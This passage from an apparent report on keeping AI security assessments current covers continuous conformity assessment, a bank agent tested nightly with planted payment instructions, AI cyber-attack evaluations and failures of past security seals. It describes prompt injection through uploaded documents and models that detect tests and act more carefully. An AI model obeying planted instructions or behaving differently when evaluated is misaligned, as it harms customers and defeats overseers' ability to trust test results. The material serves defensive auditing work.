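The registry does not record what each tool does, so Kraishan could not see changes in behaviour. *ProbeID* (2026) partly fills that gap with a small experiment that sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. From day 22 onwards, the same seven tools gave answers that differed from their original ones, although every server still reported its original version number. These changes were not necessarily dangerous, but the bank would have missed all of them if its only safeguard were to approve a particular version of a tool.

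Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found that 11.9 per cent of entries changed within 30 days. Three-quarters of the entries observed for long enough never changed, while the most active 5 per cent produced 61 per cent of the changes. These results are compatible with Kraishan's much higher figure, which covers a longer period and excludes servers that had published only one version. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the tools in its initial set by the latest versions and dropped another 22.1 per cent.

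Even if each tool rarely changes, an agent with many tools can have a high chance that at least one has changed. If an agent used ten tools picked at random from the registry, and they changed independently at Bharti's rate, the chance that at least one entry had changed after 30 days would be about 72 per cent. The bank is in a better position than a company that assembled its agent from public servers, because it wrote its two tools itself and controls when they change.

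Documents can change without anyone touching the software. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a defence may weaken after new documents enter the collection an agent searches, and recommends testing such updates for poisoned text and wrong access permissions. The partner company could edit its help pages at any time. The survey gives no figure for how often a new document defeats a defence, so the bank would have to test its own collection to find out.

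### The use changes

Suppose the agent has always accepted attachments, but in March customers mostly typed short questions about their accounts. By September, many small businesses upload invoices and ask the agent to pay them. The software hasn't changed, but the agent now reads documents written by strangers, any of which could contain planted instructions. If the March assessor planted instructions only in help pages, the assessment did not cover what has become a main route of attack.

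Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe three ways an assessment of an AI system can go out of date: the data the system receives shifts, users adapt to its answers, and people find uses the developers did not intend. They argue that auditors should treat this as a statistical problem and keep estimating the risk that a deployed system breaks its rules, instead of relying on a fixed benchmark.

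Their argument is sensible, but their position paper does not measure how quickly changes in use make an assessment obsolete. The evidence here is much thinner than for changes in tools. Organisations may not even notice that use has changed, since practitioners told Rao and colleagues that one of their difficulties is not knowing who uses which AI system. The bank can do better than most by sorting its own conversation logs by topic. If a tenth of September's conversations involve invoices and none of the March tests did, the bank knows which part of the assessment to redo.

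### Attackers improve

An assessment can also go out of date when the bank and its customers change nothing. A recent example comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

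The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with a US security firm and did not deliberately leave a way in. The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

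Several of the test conditions favoured the models:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.
- The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
- A setup error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no login details. They began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.
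- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security patches.

The models also had no internet access, which probably made the task harder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services most companies rely on. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

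Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found clearer limits in an evaluation on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. This is consistent with the simulated network result, because breaking into a simulated network is a different task from finding new flaws in the toughest real products.

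How quickly an assessment goes out of date depends more on how fast AI capabilities change than on their exact level. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts, AISI reported. AISI then predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If the people who built the test misjudged how long it would last, the bank's assessor is unlikely to have guessed better in March.

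AISI also estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. At the faster rate, the tasks would become almost six times as long between annual audits.

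Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A report from December 2025 would therefore have gone out of date in less than a year. He also expects anyone to be able to download models with similar hacking skills during 2027, because downloadable models trail the best ones by four to six months. Users could run these models without the safeguards of a commercial service.

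These results concern ordinary networks, so for the bank they apply to the servers the agent runs on, not to whether the agent obeys a planted instruction. The March report's judgements about how much effort an attack takes are the most likely to go out of date. Suppose the assessor accepted a weakness in the hosting platform because exploiting it would take a skilled team several weeks. In December the weakness is the same, but exploiting it may no longer take that much work. Attacks on the models also take little effort. In *A Red-Team Study*, an automated attacker found the failures without a human expert, and successful attacks worked within the first one or two steps.

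### The test differs from real use

Some evidence is misleading from the first day. Rao and colleagues point out that most tests before release are run in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce everything real users do, and that a model may respond differently each time it receives the same input. The March assessor might plant an instruction once, see the agent ignore it and record a pass, even though the agent would obey it on the next attempt.

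Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, and may behave differently in normal use. The bank's agent might recognise a test environment from customers named "Test User 1" and accounts that all hold exactly 1,000 euros. If it then acted more carefully, the assessment would overstate how careful it is in normal use. More realistic test data would help, but the assessor could not rule out that the agent had noticed other clues.

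*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that an irrevocable certificate based on a finite test does not bound the later harm from an adversary who keeps access to the system. Better testing alone cannot remove this limit.

### How little a clean test proves

The assessor planted 300 instructions and the agent followed none of them. If the test was perfectly realistic and nothing has changed since March, how often might the agent still fail?

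If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance is 5 per cent. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who kept trying would probably still get through.

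The bank would need 3,000 clean trials to lower the upper bound to 0.1 per cent, and 30,000 to lower it to 0.01 per cent. Small tests prove very little. In Singh's work with a simulated banking agent, 20 trials without a violation still left an upper bound of 16.8 per cent, using a slightly more cautious calculation than 3/n.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the assessor wrote 30 different attacks, each in ten wordings. If the agent treats all ten wordings alike, the test contains 30 independent trials, not 300, and the bound rises to about 10 per cent. Readers can't see this difference if the report gives only the total number of attempts.

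Even a large, independent test has a more serious weakness, because the 3/n rule assumes that future inputs come from the same mix as the test inputs. That is reasonable for accidents, such as a customer's clumsy wording that confuses the agent, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. If only one of a million possible planted instructions works, but it works every time, a random sample of 300 has about a 0.03 per cent chance of including it. The test would almost certainly find no successful attack, and the bound of 1 per cent would be correct as an average over the million instructions. But an attacker who finds the instruction that works will succeed every time, and others can copy it.

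An attacker may not need a million attempts to find it either. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* notes that attackers can watch what fails, revise their wording and combine several small weaknesses. An assessor can make the test more like a real attack by letting testers adapt in the same way. But the result then describes what those testers achieved with their time and tools, and no simple formula turns it into a limit on what a better attacker could do.

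### The cost of waiting

The bank also has to decide how long it can wait before checking again, and a simple model helps. Call any change that makes the system fail a requirement a "break". Let r be the average number of breaks a year and T the number of years between full checks. Assume that each check finds every break and that the bank repairs them at once, so the system meets every requirement right after the check.

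If breaks arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance that the system still conforms t years after a check is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the whole interval, from 0 to T, gives the share of time in conformity, (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT). The rest is time in undetected breach:

1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

At an invented rate of two breaks a year, yearly checks give an rT of 2, and the system is in breach 57 per cent of the time. The share is this high because at least one break usually occurs between checks, and the system stays in breach from the first break until the next check. With monthly checks, the share falls to 8 per cent.

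Frequent checks help much less if they cannot detect every kind of break. A nightly test with planted instructions might show that a new model is easier to fool, but not that a former employee can still edit the system prompt. Suppose daily checks catch half the kinds of break, and the other half, which together occur once a year on average, are found only at the annual audit. The assessment is then still out of date about 37 per cent of the time, nearly all of it because of breaks that the daily checks miss.

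| Schedule, with two breaks a year | Share of time in undetected breach | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full check every year | 57% | 207 |
| Full check every quarter | 21% | 78 |
| Full check every month | 8% | 29 |
| Daily check for half the kinds of break, full check every year | 37% | 135 |
| Daily check for half the kinds of break, full check every quarter | 12% | 42 |

In this example, a full check every quarter works better than an annual audit combined with daily checks that cover half the problems. This ranking depends on the invented numbers and would reverse if the daily checks caught 90 per cent of problems. Real checks also miss things and real repairs take time, so the bank would spend longer in breach than the table shows.

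The assumption of a steady rate is also wrong, but this error may make the estimate too high. Bharti found that about 1.5 per cent of registry entries changed on a typical day. Compounding that rate predicts that 35.8 per cent would have changed after 30 days, but the measured figure was 11.9 per cent because the same few entries kept changing. Breaks may cluster in a similar way. If the bank had two agents, one with four breaks a year and one with none, the average would still be two, but yearly checks would leave the agents in undetected breach for an average of 38 per cent of the time, rather than 57 per cent.

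The bank could then save money by checking the unstable agent every month and the other once a year, which would cut the average to about 7 per cent. But it would have to know in advance which agent was unstable, and in the registry, past changes predicted later ones poorly. Bharti ranked entries by how often they had changed before and simulated rechecking the top 5 per cent, which caught only about 27 per cent of the already known entries that changed next. Newly added entries had no history to rank. For checks on registry descriptions, Bharti recommends rechecking an entry whenever its text changes and regularly sweeping the whole catalogue to catch the rest.

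## How does continuous assessment of a deployed system work?

Continuous assessment rechecks a system both after changes and on a schedule, and software does most of the checking. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) sets out one such method, CABCA, which has six phases, A0 to A5. People carry out scoping (A0) and operationalisation (A1), and software then repeats the other four. One of ETSI's two worked examples runs its test weekly and the other daily, with an extra run whenever a new version goes live.

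### What the bank needs before it starts

Clause 5.2 of the specification requires a long list of preparations. The organisation has to understand the laws and standards that apply to its system, retain the lessons of earlier assessments, train its staff in AI and have monitoring software that can collect and analyse evidence automatically. It also needs people who can turn a written requirement into something a machine can measure. For each system, a named person must have the authority to accept a risk or spend money on reducing it.

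The bank could meet most of the prerequisites, but it may lack the in-depth knowledge ETSI requires of the algorithms in use and of how developers trained and validated the model. The bank only buys access to its model, and the vendor may keep those details secret. ETSI offers a partial solution, in which the vendor runs its own continuous assessment and the bank's software queries the result. If the vendor refuses, the bank can still test the agent from outside, but it arguably does not meet this prerequisite. The three-person company that sells a chatbot to dentists would struggle with nearly every prerequisite.

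### Scoping

Scoping produces the Conformity Specification, a single document containing all the requirements the agent has to meet. The bank might take some from the AI Act, some from EN 304 223 and others from its own policies. Where two requirements conflict, ETSI ranks the law above harmonised standards, and harmonised standards above industry practice and internal policy. If the bank's policy were to keep chat logs for ten years and privacy law required it to delete them sooner, the bank would follow the law.

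A source qualifies only if someone can derive measurements from it and check at least parts of it continuously. The EN 304 223 requirement that an agent "withstand" attacks qualifies because the bank can interpret it as a failure rate in a test. A requirement to have a sensible plan for handling incidents is harder to include because a nightly program cannot judge whether a plan is sensible. The bank would still need a person to check such requirements.

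ETSI expects harmonised standards to make this phase easier by supplying precise test methods and perhaps thresholds. There is little sign of this yet for security. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, has less than a page on acceptance criteria, so the bank would have to choose most of its numbers itself.

### From a requirement to a number

Operationalisation turns the Conformity Specification into measurements. The bank first chooses quality dimensions, which must include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and the avoidance of unwanted bias, so it cannot use CABCA for security alone. It then lists the risks under each dimension, writes a requirement for each risk, and chooses a metric, a threshold and a way to measure the result. Each entry must link back to the source of its requirement.

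For planted instructions, the bank's entries might look like this:

| Part of the specification | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Source | EN 304 223: the agent must withstand adversarial attacks |
| Quality dimension | Cybersecurity |
| Risk | A document that the agent reads makes it pay an attacker |
| Requirement | Planted documents do not cause payments that the customer has not authorised |
| Frequency | Every night, and whenever a new model or tool goes live |
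| Metric | Share of planted documents that cause an unauthorised payment |
| Threshold | At most 0.5% |
| Measurement | Software gives 400 planted documents to a copy of the agent with a dummy payment tool, and counts the payments |
| Evidence | Logs of all 400 attempts, which the bank keeps for a year |

The result, which ETSI calls the Operationalization Specification, is a machine-readable file that directly configures the testing software. The version for human readers comes from the same file. This prevents a common problem in audits, where engineers run a different test from the one described in the written procedure.

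The bank will probably have to design the attack test itself. DIN's *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025) covers monitoring AI systems in use, but only for performance declines that no attacker caused.

The test's value depends on its threshold. ETSI requires the bank to justify the threshold by the agent's purpose, setting and risk classification, but does not set a number. One of ETSI's examples also allows 0.5 per cent, for an assistant that might leak personal data while summarising support tickets. ETSI's reason is that tools for detecting personal data raise false alarms, which makes a limit of zero impractical. That reason does not apply to the bank, because the dummy payment tool records exactly which payments the agent made. An attacker who kept trying would also probably succeed at a rate of 0.5 per cent.

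The same example shows how a threshold can weaken a requirement. The requirement allows no readable personal data in answers or logs, yet in the sample report 0.3 per cent of them contain some and the system's status is still "conformant". Similarly, the bank's agent could make two unauthorised payments in 400 attempts and still pass a requirement whose wording permits none. Anyone who relies on the status needs to see the threshold as well as the requirement.

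The rules on risk contain a bigger loophole. If an organisation accepts a risk instead of reducing it, the assessment no longer covers that risk. The bank could accept the risk that a planted document makes the agent change a customer's phone number. Such changes would then never appear in the nightly reports, and the agent would remain "conformant" however often they happened.

### Who approves the method

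Under clause 5.1, stakeholders review and approve the Operationalization Specification before the first assessment, then separately review the results afterwards. Agreeing on a threshold in advance makes it harder for them to call it too strict after poor results.

ETSI does not specify which stakeholders must approve. Its definition of a stakeholder covers anyone with an interest in the system, so the bank might ask a regulator and a customer group, or only its own managers.

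The bank needs a new approval only after a significant change to the system, its data or the Conformity Specification. ETSI does not define "significant", but the tool for changing contact details, which the bank connected in September, should count. The threshold is in a different document, the Operationalization Specification, so clause 5.1, read literally, would let the bank raise it from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent without asking the stakeholders again. An outside auditor would probably object, and the bank has to keep every version of the file, so the change would at least be on record.

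### The loop

Each assessment cycle starts with a trigger. Some triggers are planned, such as a set time or a system update. Others respond to a problem, such as a large shift in the agent's inputs, worse performance or a security anomaly. A new model always triggers an assessment, so the September replacement would have triggered a new test the day it went live. If the vendor changed the model without telling anyone, the nightly run would test it within a day.

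The software then works through four phases:

- A2, evidence: it collects logs, settings and test results. Some measurements only require reading a log, while others need a full set of tests, such as the 400 planted documents.
- A3, analysis: it compares each result with its threshold and records any failure.
- A4, reporting: it updates the agent's status and produces a report that links each result to the requirement and the evidence.
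- A5, follow-up: the bank corrects the problem, and the next cycle shows whether the correction worked.

With continuous assessment, the bank can repair the payment tool on Wednesday afternoon and have a new result on Thursday morning. In an ordinary audit, the auditor has to come back or ask for documents to confirm the repair.

The loop tests only what is in the specification. After September, the nightly test could keep finding no unauthorised payments while the agent followed planted instructions to change customers' phone numbers. An attacker could use a changed number to intercept a security code. The bank would have to add a risk, a requirement and a metric for the new tool before the software could detect such changes.

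Under ETSI's approach, an outside assessor receives a version of the report with the test protocols, results and audit logs, while the people affected by a system get only public summaries about fairness, transparency and safety. The bank's customers could therefore learn that the agent's status had changed without learning how many payments it had made.

### Four payments in 400 documents

On Monday night the agent makes one unauthorised payment in response to the 400 planted documents. That is 0.25 per cent, so its status stays "conformant". On Tuesday night it makes four, or 1 per cent. The software marks the requirement as failed, and clause 9.4.1 requires the bank to revoke or adjust the agent's status.

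ETSI's second example shows what the report could look like. The inputs to a sales forecasting system had moved too far from its training data, with a shift of 0.27 on an index with a limit of 0.20. The system's status became "non-conformant (temporary)", and the report set an eight-day deadline for the company to retrain the model. The bank's report could use the same label, link to the logs of the four payments and set a date for a repair.

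Tuesday's result of 4 in 400 does not show that the agent's failure rate is above the bank's limit of 0.5 per cent. The uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95 per cent confidence interval, which here runs from about 0.27 to 2.5 per cent. If the true failure rate were at the lower end, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of four or more payments; at the upper end, there would be the same chance of four or fewer. The agent might therefore comfortably meet the requirement or might fail five times as often as the bank allows.

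The result also does not show that the agent got worse after Monday. If nothing had changed and the agent made five payments over the two nights, there would be more than a one in three chance of a four-to-one or five-to-none split. Monday's pass was weak evidence too, since 1 in 400 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4 per cent.

Because two payments in 400 are exactly 0.5 per cent, the alarm goes off at three or more. The chance of an alarm depends on the agent's true failure rate:

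| True failure rate | Chance of an alarm on any one night |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.25% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 76% |
| 2% | 99% |

An agent with a true rate of 0.25 per cent, half the bank's limit, would still set off the alarm on about 29 nights a year, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. An agent with a rate of 1 per cent, twice the limit, would pass on about one night in four.

The bank could reduce both errors by testing more documents. With 4,000 a night and the same threshold, each of those two agents would get the wrong result on fewer than one night in 500. But every test uses computing time, and somebody has to write or generate enough different attacks, since rewordings of the same few add little.

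Another option is to change the status only after several failures in a row. ETSI's sales example seems to work this way, since its report mentions three consecutive days above the limit. With a three-night rule, the agent at 0.25 per cent would lose its status wrongly about once in six years, but the agent at 1 per cent would take more than five nights on average to lose its status. The bank could also pool its results. If the tests on Wednesday and Thursday produced four payments each, the total would be 12 in 1,200, with an interval of about 0.52 to 1.74 per cent, which no longer includes the threshold. These figures assume fresh documents every night. If the bank reuses the same 400, three bad nights may only show that the same few documents succeed each time.

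ETSI's specification leaves this choice to the organisation. It requires the organisation to identify sources of uncertainty, including an AI system's tendency to give different answers to the same input, but only recommends documenting how much the results vary. It sets no minimum number of tests, and its clause on changing the status does not mention uncertainty. The bank should therefore write a rule into its own specification before the first run.

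The failure rate is noisy, but four documents did make the agent send money without authorisation on Tuesday, and an attacker needs only one that works. An engineer should read all four the next morning and run each again, perhaps 50 times. A document that works in 45 of 50 runs is a usable attack even if the other 399 are harmless. The bank could block payments to new accounts immediately and wait for more data before deciding on the status. If it treated the alarm purely as a statistical question, it could leave a proven attack open for days.

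### Self-assessment, outside assessment and the "living certificate"

Self-assessment is one of three ways ETSI allows the reports to be used. The bank reviews its own results and records the agent's status. The specification requires the auditing party to be independent and objective, which is hard to reconcile with the bank auditing itself. Self-assessment could still help the bank find problems early, but a customer has little reason to treat the resulting status as more than the bank's own declaration.

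In third-party assessment, the bank gives the reports and evidence to an outside auditor, which makes its own decision. The bank can open a secure connection that automatically sends new results to the auditor's software. Where applicable, the auditor also verifies or formally accepts the scope and the Operationalization Specification. For the bank, this check may matter more than the nightly data, because it lets the auditor question the 0.5 per cent limit and the risks the bank has accepted.

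In certification, an accredited certification body audits the reports, which can come from either of the other two modes. If the body also has access to the stream of evidence, the outcome can be what ETSI calls a "living certificate". The certifier's software monitors the results and can update, renew or revoke the certificate automatically. The provider is liable for the delivery and integrity of the evidence, and the certifier is liable for applying the decision rules correctly and impartially.

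The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that the bank earned in March could remain valid until 2029 however the agent behaved. A living certificate would solve that problem, but automatic revocation would make noise in the results more harmful. If one failed run were enough for revocation, the agent with a true rate of 0.25 per cent would lose its certificate on about 29 nights a year and usually get it back the next day. A business customer whose contract required a valid certificate might have grounds to complain each time. The certification scheme would have to define how many failures lead to revocation, how soon the bank can regain the certificate and whom the certifier must tell. TS 104 008 refers to such a scheme but does not supply one.

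### Protecting the evidence

The method comes largely from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) starts from the problem that, in any automated audit, most of the evidence comes from the audited organisation's computers, and the organisation could alter it.

Part of the proposed solution is an audit interface, a standard connection through which the organisation's software sends the auditor the values needed for the assessment. The bank would send two numbers, 400 attempts and four payments, along with the logs or their digital fingerprints, instead of reporting that the agent had passed. The auditor would divide the payments by the attempts and compare the result with the threshold. A standard interface also lets an auditor work with many clients whose internal software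 differs.

To make tampering harder, the auditor inspects the testing setup and takes a cryptographic fingerprint of its code and settings. The organisation then runs the setup in a sealed environment, and every delivery of evidence carries the auditor's signature. If an engineer at the bank changed the testing code to skip the hardest documents, the fingerprint would no longer match, and the auditor would have to verify the setup again before accepting more results.

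Knoblauch and Großmann also divide the duties among three parties. The organisation proposes the scope and builds the measurements, and the auditor verifies them and evaluates the evidence. The certification body sets the rules, issues or suspends certificates, and keeps a register where anyone interested can look up the scope and current status.

Sealing works less well for attack tests than for stable measurements. A sealed test shows that the agreed program ran, but not that the 400 documents resemble what attackers now use. The bank also has to keep replacing those documents as new attacks appear. If the fingerprint covers the documents, every replacement requires a new verification, but if it leaves them out, the bank could quietly choose easier ones. The auditor could avoid this by supplying the documents and keeping some of them secret.

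ETSI adopted the separate roles and allows an interface for sharing evidence, but TS 104 008 does not require a sealed environment or an auditor's fingerprint. Its protections are considerably weaker. It requires encrypted storage, lets only authorised people see the results and makes the provider liable for their integrity. If someone at the bank removed two of Tuesday's four payments from the results, the rate would fall to 0.5 per cent and the agent would pass. An outside certifier who received only the edited results would be unlikely to notice.

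### From cloud services to medical images

Knoblauch, Großmann and their colleagues first developed the method for the security of cloud services. In a pilot for EU-SEC, a European research project, they tested two services through which banks exchange sensitive personal data with regulators. Software collected evidence from both through an audit interface and checked it against a selection of controls from the Cloud Security Alliance. A certification body then issued a certificate. Knoblauch and Großmann conclude that the pilot confirmed that the method was technically applicable, but they acknowledge that it still needed human assessment and that automation meant giving up some aspects of quality assessment.

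Many cloud controls suit automation because they can be checked by reading a setting, such as whether a disk is encrypted. A program can read that setting every hour and get the same result until somebody changes it. Whether a language model resists a planted instruction is a matter of probability, as the bank's 400 documents show. The cloud pilot's success is therefore only limited evidence that automated checks will work for AI agents.

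*Towards Continuous Audit-based Certification for MLOps* (2022) extended the approach to MLOps, the practice of building, releasing and monitoring machine-learning models through largely automated steps. IML4E, a research project in which Fraunhofer took part, presented it to ETSI the same year. The 2023 version came with a technical demonstration and a first set of metrics, such as the share of missing data and a model's accuracy. Großmann chairs the AI working group of the ETSI committee that produced TS 104 008, according to ETSI (2026). The people who know the method best therefore helped to standardise it, but independent trials would be more persuasive than further demonstrations from the same institute.

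The main published trial on an AI system is also from Fraunhofer. In *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) applied CABCA to a system that answers questions about medical images and was trained on ROCO, a collection of radiology images. They took their requirements from a questionnaire by IG-NB, an alliance of the German organisations that assess medical devices before sale, and turned part of it into measurements. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (Team-NB and IG-NB, 2024), a joint edition of the questionnaire with the equivalent European association, is 28 pages long, which gives an idea of how much material there is to convert into measurements.

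Knoblauch and Shrestha aimed to assess the method's effectiveness, but their abstract describes the outcome only as an illustration of how to evaluate an AI system against industry guidelines. It gives no figures for faults found, false alarms or cost. The trial used one system and only part of the questionnaire, and the abstract mentions no attacks, hospital use or certification body. The trial is reasonable evidence that engineers can turn some written guidelines into automated checks. Researchers would have to use both the checks and an annual audit on the same systems for a year or more to learn whether the checks catch faults earlier.

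### Has anyone received such a certificate?

There is no clear case of an AI system with a CABCA certificate by late 2026. ETSI named none when it launched the specification on 27 January. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* explains how assessment results lead a certifier to issue or revoke a certificate, but does not name a certified system. The certificate that Knoblauch and Großmann report came from the cloud pilot. A certifier could have issued another without publicity, so the lack of a named example suggests, but does not prove, that no AI system has been certified.

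Some companies already sell software for the method. Knogin advertises a product that automates the full cycle in TS 104 008, starts an assessment after a new model or a security incident, and makes later changes to the records detectable. The bank could buy such a product instead of writing its own, but it would still have to choose the risks, metrics and thresholds, and having the software would not make it certified.

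Claims for the method have become more ambitious. Fraunhofer FOKUS writes that ordinary audits take place every six to twelve months and that CABCA "eliminates these gaps". More accurately, CABCA shortens the gaps for problems it can measure, since a fault can still go undetected for six days between weekly tests. *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) extends the method to general-purpose models, such as the one the bank buys, and proposes a "continuously valid" declaration of conformity. If the vendor issued one, the bank's software could check it every night, but the bank would still have to test its own agent.

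## How well have seals, checklists and continuous monitoring worked in computer security?

Security certificates for AI are too new for anyone to know whether their holders suffer fewer attacks. AIUC-1 launched in 2025, and CABCA has no known certificate holders. Ordinary computer security has a much longer record, including seals on shopping websites, a British checklist for small firms and two American programmes of automated monitoring. Many of the studies of these are old, and their percentages describe the web of their time, but today's AI schemes have similar methods and incentives.

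### A seal that untrustworthy sites wanted more

TRUSTe was the best-known seller of privacy seals to websites in the early 2000s. A site paid up to $7,999 a year to show the TRUSTe seal on its registration or checkout page. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal among about half a million of the most visited websites. It measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed, and it installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

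Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without the seal. The difference remained when Edelman took popularity into account, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail the tests.

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal. Economists call this adverse selection. A famous bookshop gains little from a seal, but a site that offers "free" gifts in return for personal details gains a lot, so it is more likely to buy one if seals are easy to get. A test address given to Maxmoolah,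 a certified site of this kind, received 485 emails a week as a result.

The seal seems to have got worse over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. (This figure differs from the 5.4 per cent because it includes less popular sites.) Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name and that worse sites later took advantage of it. But he had no measurements from 1998, so he had to assume that sites had not changed their behaviour since then.

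TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change something first. Even if both claims are true, they don't contradict Edelman, because a certifier can reject some bad applicants and improve the others and still certify a group that is worse than average. TRUSTe also pointed out that Maxmoolah and another site Edelman had criticised no longer had the seal, which Edelman (2006) accepted.

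A better objection to Edelman's study is that SiteAdvisor measured things the seal did not cover. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking the rules. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that ordinary visitors treated the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. His study is therefore good evidence that visitors were wrong to treat it that way, but it does not show how often certified sites broke TRUSTe's rules. Customers who see an ISO/IEC 42001 seal beside the bank's chat window could make the same mistake.

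Enforcement was also weak. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change its practices.

A competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine, came from the Better Business Bureau, an American business association, which examined applicants in more detail. Only three of its 287 sites in the data, or 1 per cent, were untrustworthy. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if its members had been exactly as risky as other sites, there would still have been about a 7 per cent chance of finding three or fewer bad ones. The careful checks made the scheme slow, and few sites joined. The Bureau closed it to new applicants before Edelman's paper came out.

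### Daily scans that missed simple flaws

Security seals are a closer comparison for AI security because their sellers test the customer's website. *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) examined ten sellers, including the antivirus companies McAfee and Symantec. Their software usually scanned each site daily or weekly, about as often as the bank tests its agent.

The researchers found 8,302 websites with these seals, over a third of them shops. They matched 2,238 of them with sites of the same type and similar popularity that had no seal, then looked for nine signs of good or bad security practice. Only three signs differed significantly between the two groups, and the sites without seals did better on two of those. These signs are indirect, since a site can follow good practice and still have a serious flaw.

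In a more direct test, the researchers built a web shop with 12 known flaws and obtained seals or free trials for it from eight of the sellers. The best scanner found five of the 11 flaws within its scope, and two scanners found none. Some of the flaws were obscure, but only half the scanners found a textbook case of SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into the information sent to a website.

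The researchers also asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them by hand, and nine agreed. With one working day for each site, they found severe flaws in seven. In three of the four shops among them, they could order goods at whatever price they liked. They found a flaw in another shop before any testing, when an apostrophe in their request caused a database error. The nine sites are not a representative sample, because owners who volunteered may have been unusually worried about security or unusually confident. The results from the shop the researchers built are more reliable, because the researchers knew exactly which flaws it had.

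Frequent scanning did not solve this problem, because a scanner that cannot recognise a flaw will miss it every time it runs.

A site could also easily deceive the scanners because they always connected from the same range of internet addresses. The researchers added two lines to their web server's settings that sent the scanners to a harmless page, and this worked against every seal seller they tested. The owner of an insecure shop could do the same to keep the seal, and an attacker could do it to hide malicious software.

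The other weakness was the way sellers withdrew a seal. If an owner did not fix a flaw in time, most sellers made the seal invisible. Customers could not tell such a site from one that had never bought a seal, but a program could, because the page still requested the image. Over two months, Van Goethem and colleagues saw seals appear or disappear on 333 sites. An attacker could use such a list to choose targets. Leaving the seal in place would protect the site but mislead its customers, so the researchers recommended giving owners a few days to fix a flaw before the seal changed.

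### Card payments and the scanners that said yes

PCI SSC, the card companies' joint council, sets a security standard for shops that take card payments. These shops have a stronger reason to be secure than shops that buy a seal, because if they don't comply they may lose their account with the bank that handles their card payments. Every shop fills in a questionnaire and has an outside company scan its systems each quarter, but only those with more than a million card transactions a year may also need an on-site audit.

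Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested the scanners in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* by building a shop with 35 flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those 29 to pass. The researchers ordered a scan, fixed only what the scanning company required, and repeated the process until the shop passed. All six scanners eventually certified the shop while it still had major flaws.

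| Scanner | Flaws found at first, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
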